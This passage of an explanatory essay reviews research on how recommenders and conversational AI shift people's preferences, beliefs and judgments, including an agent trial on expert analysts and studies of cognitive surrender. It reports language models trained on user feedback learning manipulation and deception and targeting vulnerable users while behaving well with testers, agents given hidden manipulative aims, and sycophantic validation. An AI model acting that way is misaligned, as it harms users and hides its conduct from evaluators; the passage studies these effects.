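This gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because the original person's objections don't count. In Bob's case, the system no longer loses 100 points at first. If it exposes him to conspiracy theories once and he then rates that step as a conspiracy theorist, it gets 100 points, compared with 10 for doing nothing. For a language model, the equivalent would be any wording that wins over the rater, including flattery, an authoritative tone, or leaving out inconvenient information.

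The comparison is looser for language models than for recommenders. It depends on treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate step that may shift the rater's opinion, which Carroll and colleagues concede is a stretch. It also depends on raters beginning each comparison in the same frame of mind. If a whole response counts as one step, the standard method looks more like an objective that considers only the next step. And if the rater is a paid worker judging someone else's conversation, the system's incentive is to influence the rater, and any effect on the user is indirect.

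The match between training methods and objectives also depends on idealised assumptions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's record of an interaction reveals the person's cognitive state, that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way, and that training covers the situations that arise later. In practice, a reward model combines the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues argue that this mixture would probably still reward influence, because nobody designed it to make the right trade-offs between earlier and later preferences. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they don't prove it, and it gives little indication of how strong the incentive would be.

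### Experiments on simulated users

An ordinary learning algorithm might not learn to influence what users want, even if doing so would earn the best score. Researchers first tested whether one would by using simulated users, whose preferences they could inspect directly.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change users hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they warn that a different learning algorithm or training procedure can reveal it. Developers could therefore keep the same objective, change only the training method, and find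 that a previously harmless system had begun to change its users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a simple media service and trained its recommender with Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned to choose items that changed the simulated users' content preferences, and to exploit the change.

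In a further simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one recommender without restriction and another with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They then scored the recommendations by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had after receiving random recommendations.

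| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unrestricted recommender was clearly better on the measure closest to engagement, but it had almost no value when judged by the users' initial preferences, and even less when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have developed. In that test, the recommenders were trained with direct access to how the simulated users worked. When the researchers instead trained them on an estimated model of the users, the unrestricted one scored 6.40 by preferences at the time and −1.24 by initial preferences. A company that measured only engagement would have chosen the unrestricted recommender in both cases.

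In these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. If the rules make preferences easy to shift, a good learning algorithm should discover that. The experiments therefore provide evidence about algorithms but little evidence about people. They don't answer the objection that real preferences are so hard to shift that a recommender would gain more by showing people what they already like.

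Later work studied language models instead of recommenders. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model directly on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, as well as on ratings from paid workers. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception.

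Williams and Carroll also varied the share of users who were vulnerable to such tactics. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to catch, because a tester who picked 50 users at random from such a population would have about a 36 per cent chance of picking no vulnerable ones and seeing only good conduct.

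This experiment is stronger evidence than the recommender simulations that training on people's reactions can produce manipulation, because the systems were language models doing recognisable tasks. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a user who gives a thumbs up to a deceptive answer may want the same thing as before and wrongly believe they got it. In Burr and colleagues' terms, much of this behaviour is deception, which acts on what the user expects and need not change what they value. The users were also simulated, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would respond the same way.

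### Whether deployed feeds change people

Arguments about social media often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that a feed's objective rewards changing people, that the feed does change them, and that it does so intentionally.

An incentive is a property of the objective, so analyzing the objective can show whether the incentive exists, as in Bob's case. An incentive may have no effect if training never produces the policy that would exploit it. An effect is a difference between how people turn out with the feed and how they would have turned out without it. It can occur without an incentive, for example because developers trained the system badly. Intention concerns whether the system acts as it does because of how that will affect the person.

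Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of their definition of an influence incentive. They imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy ignores the person, but if its random actions change people's preferences, the objective still creates an influence incentive. Under earlier definitions, this change would count as an accidental side effect because the system gains nothing from it. The broader definition is better suited to protecting users, since an accident may change them just as much, but less suited to accusing a system of manipulation.

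Intention is also hard to find in software of this kind. Burr and colleagues note that a learning system need not work out the consequences of each action. Its training may find a rule of thumb by chance and then refine it. A feed could learn that a certain kind of post at a certain hour keeps people scrolling, yet contain nothing like a plan to change them.

A slow campaign like the conversion of Bob requires planning ahead, because the system accepts an early loss for a later gain. Carroll and colleagues report that most deployed recommenders choose each item for its immediate results, despite growing interest in reinforcement learning. But they show that a recommender can in effect plan ahead even when it considers only one choice at a time. In 2016, for example, YouTube selected videos by predicting how long a user would keep watching over the whole session. That prediction depends on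 what the user does after the current video and on what the system recommends next.

Suppose a company deploys such a system, records what happens, retrains the predictor on the new data, and repeats. Each round of retraining improves the estimate of what a recommendation leads to under the current policy, and each new policy picks the recommendations with the highest estimates. Reinforcement learning uses the same cycle of evaluation and improvement. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy that is best for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues add that real systems may fall well short of this, because user behaviour keeps shifting, good estimates are hard to obtain, and companies filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. They regard it as an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

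Burr and colleagues describe a controversial Facebook experiment in which Kramer and colleagues estimated users' emotional states from their words and reported that they could influence those states by selectively showing users different kinds of content. This supports the claim that a feed can affect its readers. But the researchers chose the content themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that training for engagement would lead a feed to do the same. It was also a single intervention, and the reported effect was a change in mood, not a lasting change in what people want. Burr and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could amplify such effects in the most susceptible users, but the experiment did not test this.

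Claims about longer-lasting changes are often more speculative. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, stimulating content, which may shorten people's attention spans and reduce their interest in longer works. This is plausible, but people may also spend less time on long videos simply because the recommender shows them fewer.

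An experiment can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to either a feed trained for engagement or a simple default, such as posts in chronological order. Both groups are later offered the same choices outside the feed. If their choices differ, the feed has changed more than what was on offer. If there is no average difference, the result is harder to interpret. If a feed strongly affected only 2 per cent of its users, like the vulnerable group in Williams and Carroll's simulations, the average effect would be one-fiftieth of the effect on those users, and a trial of ordinary size could easily miss it. A trial lasting a few weeks could also miss a change that takes years.

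## How conversation with AI changes judgments and choices

A feed can only select what people see, but a conversational assistant can also argue for an option and answer objections. The assistant's influence is easier to test, because an experimenter can tell it which side to take, keep the facts the same, and see whether people's choices shift toward that side.

Suppose Ruth, the teacher who wants her evenings free, asks her assistant about two job offers. The assistant may fail to mention that she could stay at her school part-time, get the working hours wrong, or describe both jobs accurately but dwell on the salaries. It may also leave her more confident in her choice than she should be. Researchers have studied all of these effects, though seldom separately. The clearest evidence is about changes in how much weight people give to different considerations when nobody has misled them about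 the facts.

### Which options come to mind

Some writing assistants suggest the next few words as a person types, so the person sees one way to continue before thinking of their own. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. These writers could ignore its suggestions, but their posts leaned towards its side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

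The survey is better evidence of changed opinions than the posts, because someone in a hurry might accept a slanted sentence without believing it. Still, people like to be consistent, so some writers may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just written. The assistant would then have changed their minds by getting them to make the argument themselves.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2024) reports similar shifts on several contested public issues, based on two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Warning people that the assistant was biased did not prevent the shifts.

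An assistant might also change which questions a person asks. A commentary in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that someone can reject every suggestion a machine makes and still end up thinking about different questions. This effect is hard to measure because the experimenter needs to know what the person would have thought of alone. Researchers could ask people to list their options before and after a conversation, but the writing experiments instead measured opinions on questions the researchers had already chosen.

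### What people hear about the facts

Language models have quickly become more persuasive. Anthropic compared the first three generations of its Claude models and found that each was more persuasive than the last. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, did not differ statistically in persuasiveness from arguments written by people. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are especially informative because giving money away costs people more than changing a survey answer.

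Conversational AI persuades people partly by supplying a great deal of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The models were more persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, but the training and instructions that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. A person who changes their mind after such a conversation may respond sensibly to what they heard and still end up with a false picture. Sharma and colleagues describe this as one form of situational disempowerment.

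Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Bob, the invented user whom a feed turned into a conspiracy theorist, changed in the opposite direction. The same ability to answer a person's particular reasons could presumably be used to instil false beliefs or correct them.

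These experiments mainly measured beliefs and attitudes. Someone who learns that a job has late shifts may turn it down even though their preferences haven't changed. To test whether an assistant can change a choice without providing new facts, an experimenter has to give everyone the same facts and vary only the argument.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) describes a trial that did this. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from coincidences. The article starts from the common assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent does the labour and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The full paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

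The analysts received data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to work out whether an advisory programme made farms more productive, and then recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it. They did the work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On the way they made four decisions about method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out from Anthropic's diagram of the design:

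- **The measure of productivity:** crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- **The comparison:** adjusting for differences in the farms' levels, or a method known as difference-in-differences, which compares how much farms in the programme changed with how much other farms changed.
- **The farms to assess:** the cooperative's whole membership, or only the farms enrolled in the programme.
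- **The weighting:** counting every farm equally, or counting farms in proportion to what they produce.

An analyst could defend either option in each case, but the choice can change the conclusion. For example, a hypothetical farm harvests 100 tonnes at a cost of $50,000. After receiving advice, it harvests 106 tonnes on the same land at a cost of $53,000. Its yield per hectare has risen by 6 per cent, but its yield per dollar hasn't changed. Whether the advice worked depends on whether land or money matters more, which can't be determined from the data.

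For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent was not allowed to distort the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know that their agent favoured one option from the start.

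The coin flip makes the result easy to interpret. Suppose the agent has no influence, and a share *p* of analysts choose option A. The agent favours A half the time and B half the time, regardless of what the analyst thinks. The chance that the analyst's choice matches the agent's leaning is therefore

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

This holds for any value of *p*. Even if every analyst preferred yield per hectare, only half of them would have an agent that favoured it. Without influence, then, choices should match the agent's leaning about 50 per cent of the time. In the trial, they matched 86 per cent of the time.

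Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the effect as the difference in how often analysts chose option A when the agent favoured A and when it favoured B. With groups of equal size, this difference is twice the match rate minus one:

2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

That agrees with the effect of 72 percentage points in the paper. For example, if 72 of 100 analysts facing one decision would choose whatever their agent favoured, and the other 28 would choose the same option regardless of the agent, then half of those 28 would match their agent by luck, making a total of 72 + 14 = 86. If some analysts chose the opposite of what their agent favoured, more than 72 must have followed their agent to produce the same result.

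The effect was large for all four decisions. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial, gives match rates of 92 per cent for the productivity measure, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the comparison and 81 for the choice of farms.

### Changing a view already taken

Experts may form a view only as they work, so an analyst who follows an agent has not necessarily abandoned an earlier view. But some of the analysts had already taken a side before the agent made its case. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other side, compared with only 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

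Even if the analysts' first views were casual, there is little reason to treat them as noise, because another experiment suggests that casual leanings can predict choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which people said which way they were leaning on 30 tasks, such as how much money to share with someone else, before they made a decision. They earned nothing for answering carefully, yet in the control group their leanings predicted their eventual choices in every task, with statistical significance in 29 of them. The analysts' first views may have been weaker or stronger than these leanings.

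The gap between 60 and 6 per cent does not show how many analysts the agent talked out of their first view, because every agent had a leaning. Agreement from the agent may have kept some analysts from having second thoughts. An agent with no leaning would have been a better baseline for both effects.

### From the method to the recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour either rolling out the programme or discontinuing it, but this had much less effect. When it favoured a rollout, 54 per cent of analysts recommended one, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured discontinuation. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points in their main analysis, with a *p*-value of 0.069, meaning that a result at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the agent's leaning had no effect. Without adjustments for participants' characteristics, the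 *p*-value was 0.037. TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Studio Anthropic* points out that the 0.069 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction and is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. The evidence that the agent's leaning directly affected the recommendation is therefore weak.

The analysts may not have kept control of the decision that mattered most, whether to recommend rolling out the programme or discontinuing it. Obozrevatel reports that they compared the programme's estimated benefit with a set threshold of a 3 to 4 per cent gain in productivity, but their earlier choices had helped to determine that estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation using only the leanings on the four decisions about method, and were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

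This analysis was exploratory (the researchers had not registered it as a main test), so it needs repeating. But the mechanism is simple. An analyst could ignore the agent's advice about the programme, compare the estimate with the threshold, and still reach a conclusion that followed from a series of coin flips. A manager who checked only the last step would find nothing wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the agent's leaning made analysts recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.110).

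### What the 86 per cent leaves open

The researchers strengthened the agents' leanings to measure their effect, and they caution that the influence may be weaker in ordinary work. It may depend on what the expert already thinks, how clear the task is, and how the particular model behaves. The trial also covered only one task in one profession, with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 86 per cent figure is best read as what a persuasive agent can do to experts on questions without a right answer, not as an estimate of how often experts defer to AI.

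The trial may understate the problem in one respect, though. Its coin flips sent analysts in different directions, so their errors would tend to cancel out. A widely used model will lean the same way for everyone. If ten research teams consult it, their conclusions may agree and look like ten independent confirmations, even though they partly reflect the model's preferences. The researchers are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where agents already run experiments whose results people are supposed to check.

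TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not the same as giving up intellectual independence. That is true of each analyst taken separately, since an analyst who accepts a good case for yield per hectare has responded to a reason. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have accepted a good case for yield per dollar instead. Although they responded to reasons, the agent determined which reasons they heard argued well. Ruth's case raises the same difficulty, because her assistant can serve her reasons faithfully after helping to form them.

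Most research on how people rely on AI cannot detect this, because it counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, which is possible only when there is a correct answer. Neither option in the trial was wrong, so an analyst who followed the agent every time made no identifiable mistake.

The trial also does not show that the analysts would have done better alone. Another 11 people worked without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and 6 of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50. Because these 11 chose to work alone and had less experience on average, the difference may have little to do with the agent. It is still a reason not to treat every instance of deference as a loss.

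### Advice that works against the person

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), a randomised trial with 233 participants, tested whether AI agents could influence people to make harmful choices. Participants talked with one of three agents about financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. A neutral agent tried to help them. Two manipulative agents had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and one of these also had a set of established psychological tactics to use.

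| Share who shifted towards a harmful option | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative agent | 62.3% | 41.5–42.3% with or without the tactics |
| Manipulative agent with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5–42.3% with or without the tactics |

The hidden aim added roughly 25 to 30 points in both settings, and the list of tactics added nothing. Apparently the model could work out its own tactics once it was given the aim. This matters for training, because a system that learns to pursue a score at the user's expense would not need to be taught how to manipulate. More than a third of the people who spoke to the neutral agent about money also shifted towards a harmful option, so counting shifts without a comparison group would greatly exaggerate the effect of manipulation.

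The analysts' trial and this one both concern particular choices, whereas an experiment from September 2026 examined how people prioritize different values. After conversations of at most ten minutes, these priorities had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, but the shift had faded by the next task.

People's deep and lasting principles can hardly disappear between one task and the next. The conversation more likely changed which considerations were uppermost in their minds when they answered. But even a temporary shift can affect an important decision. Suppose Ruth has until six o'clock to accept a job offer and spends the last ten minutes discussing salaries with her AI assistant. If the conversation makes salary seem more important to her than it usually does, she may have to decide before her priorities return to normal.

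### How sure people become

People who are sure of an answer usually don't look for more information or ask a friend, as they might if they were unsure. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants in all, that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The experimenters gave some of them deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI.

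People who saw the AI's suggestions said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising them for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Part of the effect may come from people accepting answers without examining them, but the rise in confidence is a separate harm because it removes the doubt that would have led them to check.

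The analysts showed no such pattern. Mediafax reports that those who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as those who did not. Their confidence therefore didn't indicate who had been swayed. This is compatible with the July results. The questions in those experiments had correct answers that people mostly didn't know, so a suggestion gave them an answer they lacked. The analysts were experts choosing between sound methods, and may have felt confident whichever they chose.

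### Whether people notice

After the task, Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts what they had decided and why. Most recalled their decisions accurately, so they had been paying attention. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as those who gave it more of the credit, so their feeling of ownership did not show that they had decided independently.

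When the analysts justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts were asked why they had made their choices, and a good answer to that question gives reasons without needing to say where they came from. Several press reports are therefore misleading when they describe the 15 per cent as having admitted taking their arguments from the AI.

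So the silence of the other 85 per cent does not prove that they were unaware of the agent's influence, let alone that they were hiding it. The researchers leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. But a supervisor reading the analysts' answers could not have told how much the agent had contributed. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

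Expertise may not help people notice that AI has influenced them. The Transmitter's commentary argues that rejecting a bad answer and noticing that one's own framing has changed are different skills, and that experts often lack the second. It cites an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing and tended to give longer sentences after higher rolls. In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. These results show that irrelevant numbers and automated advice can sway experts. They are weaker evidence that experts don't notice the influence, because people can notice it and still fail to correct for it. This seems to have happened when Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about a biased assistant.

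### How large the changes are and how long they last

The experiments used different measures, so their results can't be ranked by size. For example, a shift of 0.4 points on a rating scale can't be compared with a 72-point difference in how often people choose an option. Comparing the experiments does show that the evidence on how long the effects last varies.

| Experiment | Contact with the AI | Change | Evidence on duration |
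|---|---|---|---|
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | One task, median 65 minutes | 72 points in choices of method | Within the task |
| Sabour and colleagues | Conversations about set decisions | About 25 to 30 points more shifts towards harm | Measured after the conversations |
| Value priorities, September 2026 | At most 10 minutes | 0.31 to 0.43 scale points | Faded by the next task |
| Costello and colleagues | One conversation | About 20 per cent less belief in a conspiracy theory | At least two months |
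| Emotional conversation | 28 days | Preference for AI up 11.6 points, or down 1.2 | Over the 28 days |

The longest-lasting change in the table is in a belief, and the shortest is in the priority of values. This may be because people can remember a good argument about facts and repeat it to themselves, whereas a change of emphasis fades once the conversation moves on. But two experiments with different subjects, lengths and measures are not enough to establish a rule.

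The 28-day trial comes closest of these studies to measuring lasting preferences. It compared people who had personal conversations with AI with people who had non-personal ones. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal condition and fell by 1.2 in the other. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of making the conversations personal is therefore 11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 points. The small fall suggests that what people talked about, rather than familiarity with AI, increased their preference for it. The trial does not show whether the preference would have lasted through a month without the AI, or whether people would have acted on it when a friend was available.

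Short experiments could miss larger effects. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that influence accumulates over time, differs between users, and depends on where and how people use a system. Tests that examine only a model's responses can identify persuasive arguments but cannot measure their effect on people. A single session with a stranger's data also can't reproduce months of conversation with an assistant that knows a person's worries.

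Short experiments could also exaggerate AI's influence. The analysts had no stake in the cooperative, and measuring productivity by the hectare would not harm them. People may defend their views harder when the outcome affects them, and outside the laboratory they can consult colleagues, take more time to decide, or hear the other side from someone else. The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' research show that AI can persuade people to give away money, but one donation does not show that a person has become more generous or will support the same cause next year.

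To test for a lasting preference, the researchers would need to invite the analysts back some months later and have them analyse data on an unrelated programme without an agent. If those whose agents had argued for yield per dollar still chose it more often, the conversation would have had a lasting effect. But the analysts might have changed their beliefs about which method is sounder, rather than what they wanted. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to ask them what they thought the measure was for.

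## How people hand over the reasoning itself

The analysts who adopted their agent's methods heard an argument and could have answered it. People can also leave the reasoning to the AI. Suppose Ruth pastes two job offers into her assistant, asks which one to take, and accepts its choice without ever forming a view of her own, so the assistant doesn't have to change her mind.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If Ruth chose the laboratory because its shifts end at five, she will know to reconsider when they start ending at eight. But she may not realize that the new hours matter if she chose it because the assistant did. She can't easily tell when the job stops serving her goal, because she doesn't know why it did.

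Getting help with thinking doesn't always have this result. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. In offloading, a person gives a tool part of a task and uses the result in their own reasoning, as Ruth would if she asked for the travel time to each job and then compared the jobs herself. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts an AI system's reasoning or answer without examining it.

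### How an answer replaces a judgment

Before Ruth can compare two jobs, she normally has to decide what would make one better, such as whether free evenings matter more to her than pay. An assistant that recommends a job straight away makes this decision for her, and she may not notice there was one to make. Search engines used to return a list of sources for people to compare. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that chatbots search, compare and summarise in a single reply, so people lose the chance to do this work themselves.

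People can mistake an AI system's fluency for competence. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, examine chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models generate before an answer. This text reads like someone working through a problem, but it may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues argue, without an experiment of their own, that human-like wording makes a system seem capable of judging, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it judges better than they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI system relied on it more, though the study did not establish that the attribution caused the reliance.

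People usually check a tool when something seems wrong with it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that a damaged shovel looks damaged, and that radiologists can see when a patient breathes during an MRI and will pause the scan. Most AI systems give no comparable signal, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one. People may also scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

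Asking the assistant whether it is sure is also a weak check. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users disputed the answers of 14 models. The models validated the user in 85 per cent of their replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. An apology therefore does not reliably show that the model has changed its answer, or that it should have.

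Finally, the person may come to remember the conclusion as their own. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a person who surrenders "adopts that decision as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Researchers have tested this step least. Shaw and Nave measured whether people followed the AI and how confident they felt, but not whose conclusion they thought it was. The analysts' trial comes closer to testing this, because people were asked how far the recommendation was their own.

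### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

Psychologists studied a similar problem with automated equipment long before chatbots existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a nurse might give a dose that the patient's chart rules out because the system recommends it, or overlook a bad reaction because no alarm sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked these errors to complacency, because people check an aid less closely as they come to trust it.

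Shaw and Nave consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias. In their view, automation bias refers to particular errors, whereas surrender is a disposition to stop deliberating and accept the system's answer in place of one's own. The boundary is less sharp than they suggest, because a nurse who unthinkingly follows a wrong recommendation has arguably surrendered too. The more important difference is that an alarm covers one task, while a chatbot will answer almost any question and give reasons for its answer.

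Shaw and Nave looked for surrender using the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory, and 238 of them had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those who had it answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared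 with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave then ran two more experiments. In one, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds per question. In the other, with 450 people, some received payment for right answers and immediate feedback on each answer. In all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot usually accepted its answer.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
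|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The rates at which people followed wrong advice overstate how often the chatbot changed their answers. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so someone who would have said 10 cents without the chatbot still counts as following it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. In the first experiment, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when there was no chatbot, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those questions. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those questions by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, which is still a large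 effect given that people were free to ignore it.

The experiments also don't show directly that people stopped thinking. Across all three, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, and Shaw and Nave classify these cases as surrender. But some of these people may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, in which case they reasoned badly but still did the reasoning themselves.

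### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who trusts neither their own answer nor the machine's can decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people do this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Theirs are the July experiments mentioned earlier, in which wrong suggestions made people more confident.

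The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the language model was almost always wrong. In Study 1a, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. When the researchers repeated the study with 310 people and pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

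Three larger studies, with 812, 843 and 853 people, also varied payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost them nothing. Those in Study 2 learned this rule once, at the start, while those in Studies 3 and 4 saw a reminder with every question. People chose whether to consult the AI in Studies 2 and 3, but in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically.

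| Study | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also displaced right answers they would have given without it. Across the three studies, unpaid people got 27.5 per cent of all the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, but people gave them up for suggestions that were nearly always wrong. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, unpaid people's average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

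Marcoccia and colleagues connect this rise to earlier findings that people who search the internet overrate how well they can explain things, perhaps because they confuse information they can get with information they have. They also argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation because the AI was so unreliable, but the participants did not know it was unreliable. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly had some reason to expect the same here, and several newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. No one has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear as completely when the advice is usually right.

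### Willingness and capacity

Paying people restored some of their own judgment. In Studies 3 and 4, unpaid AI users said "I don't know" less often and were less accurate than unpaid people without AI. Payment closed about a fifth of the gap in "I don't know" answers and about a third of the gap in accuracy. In Study 2, where people were told the payment rule only once, payment improved AI users' accuracy but barely changed how often they said "I don't know".

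A ten-cent payment can't give people knowledge they lack, such as the colour of a turtle, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity. Study 4 supports this best, because the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it, and those who stood to gain or lose money still got twice as many questions right as those who didn't. Paid participants might have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But then payment should also have helped people without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it did not. More probably, paid participants trusted their own memories or guesses over the AI's suggestion.

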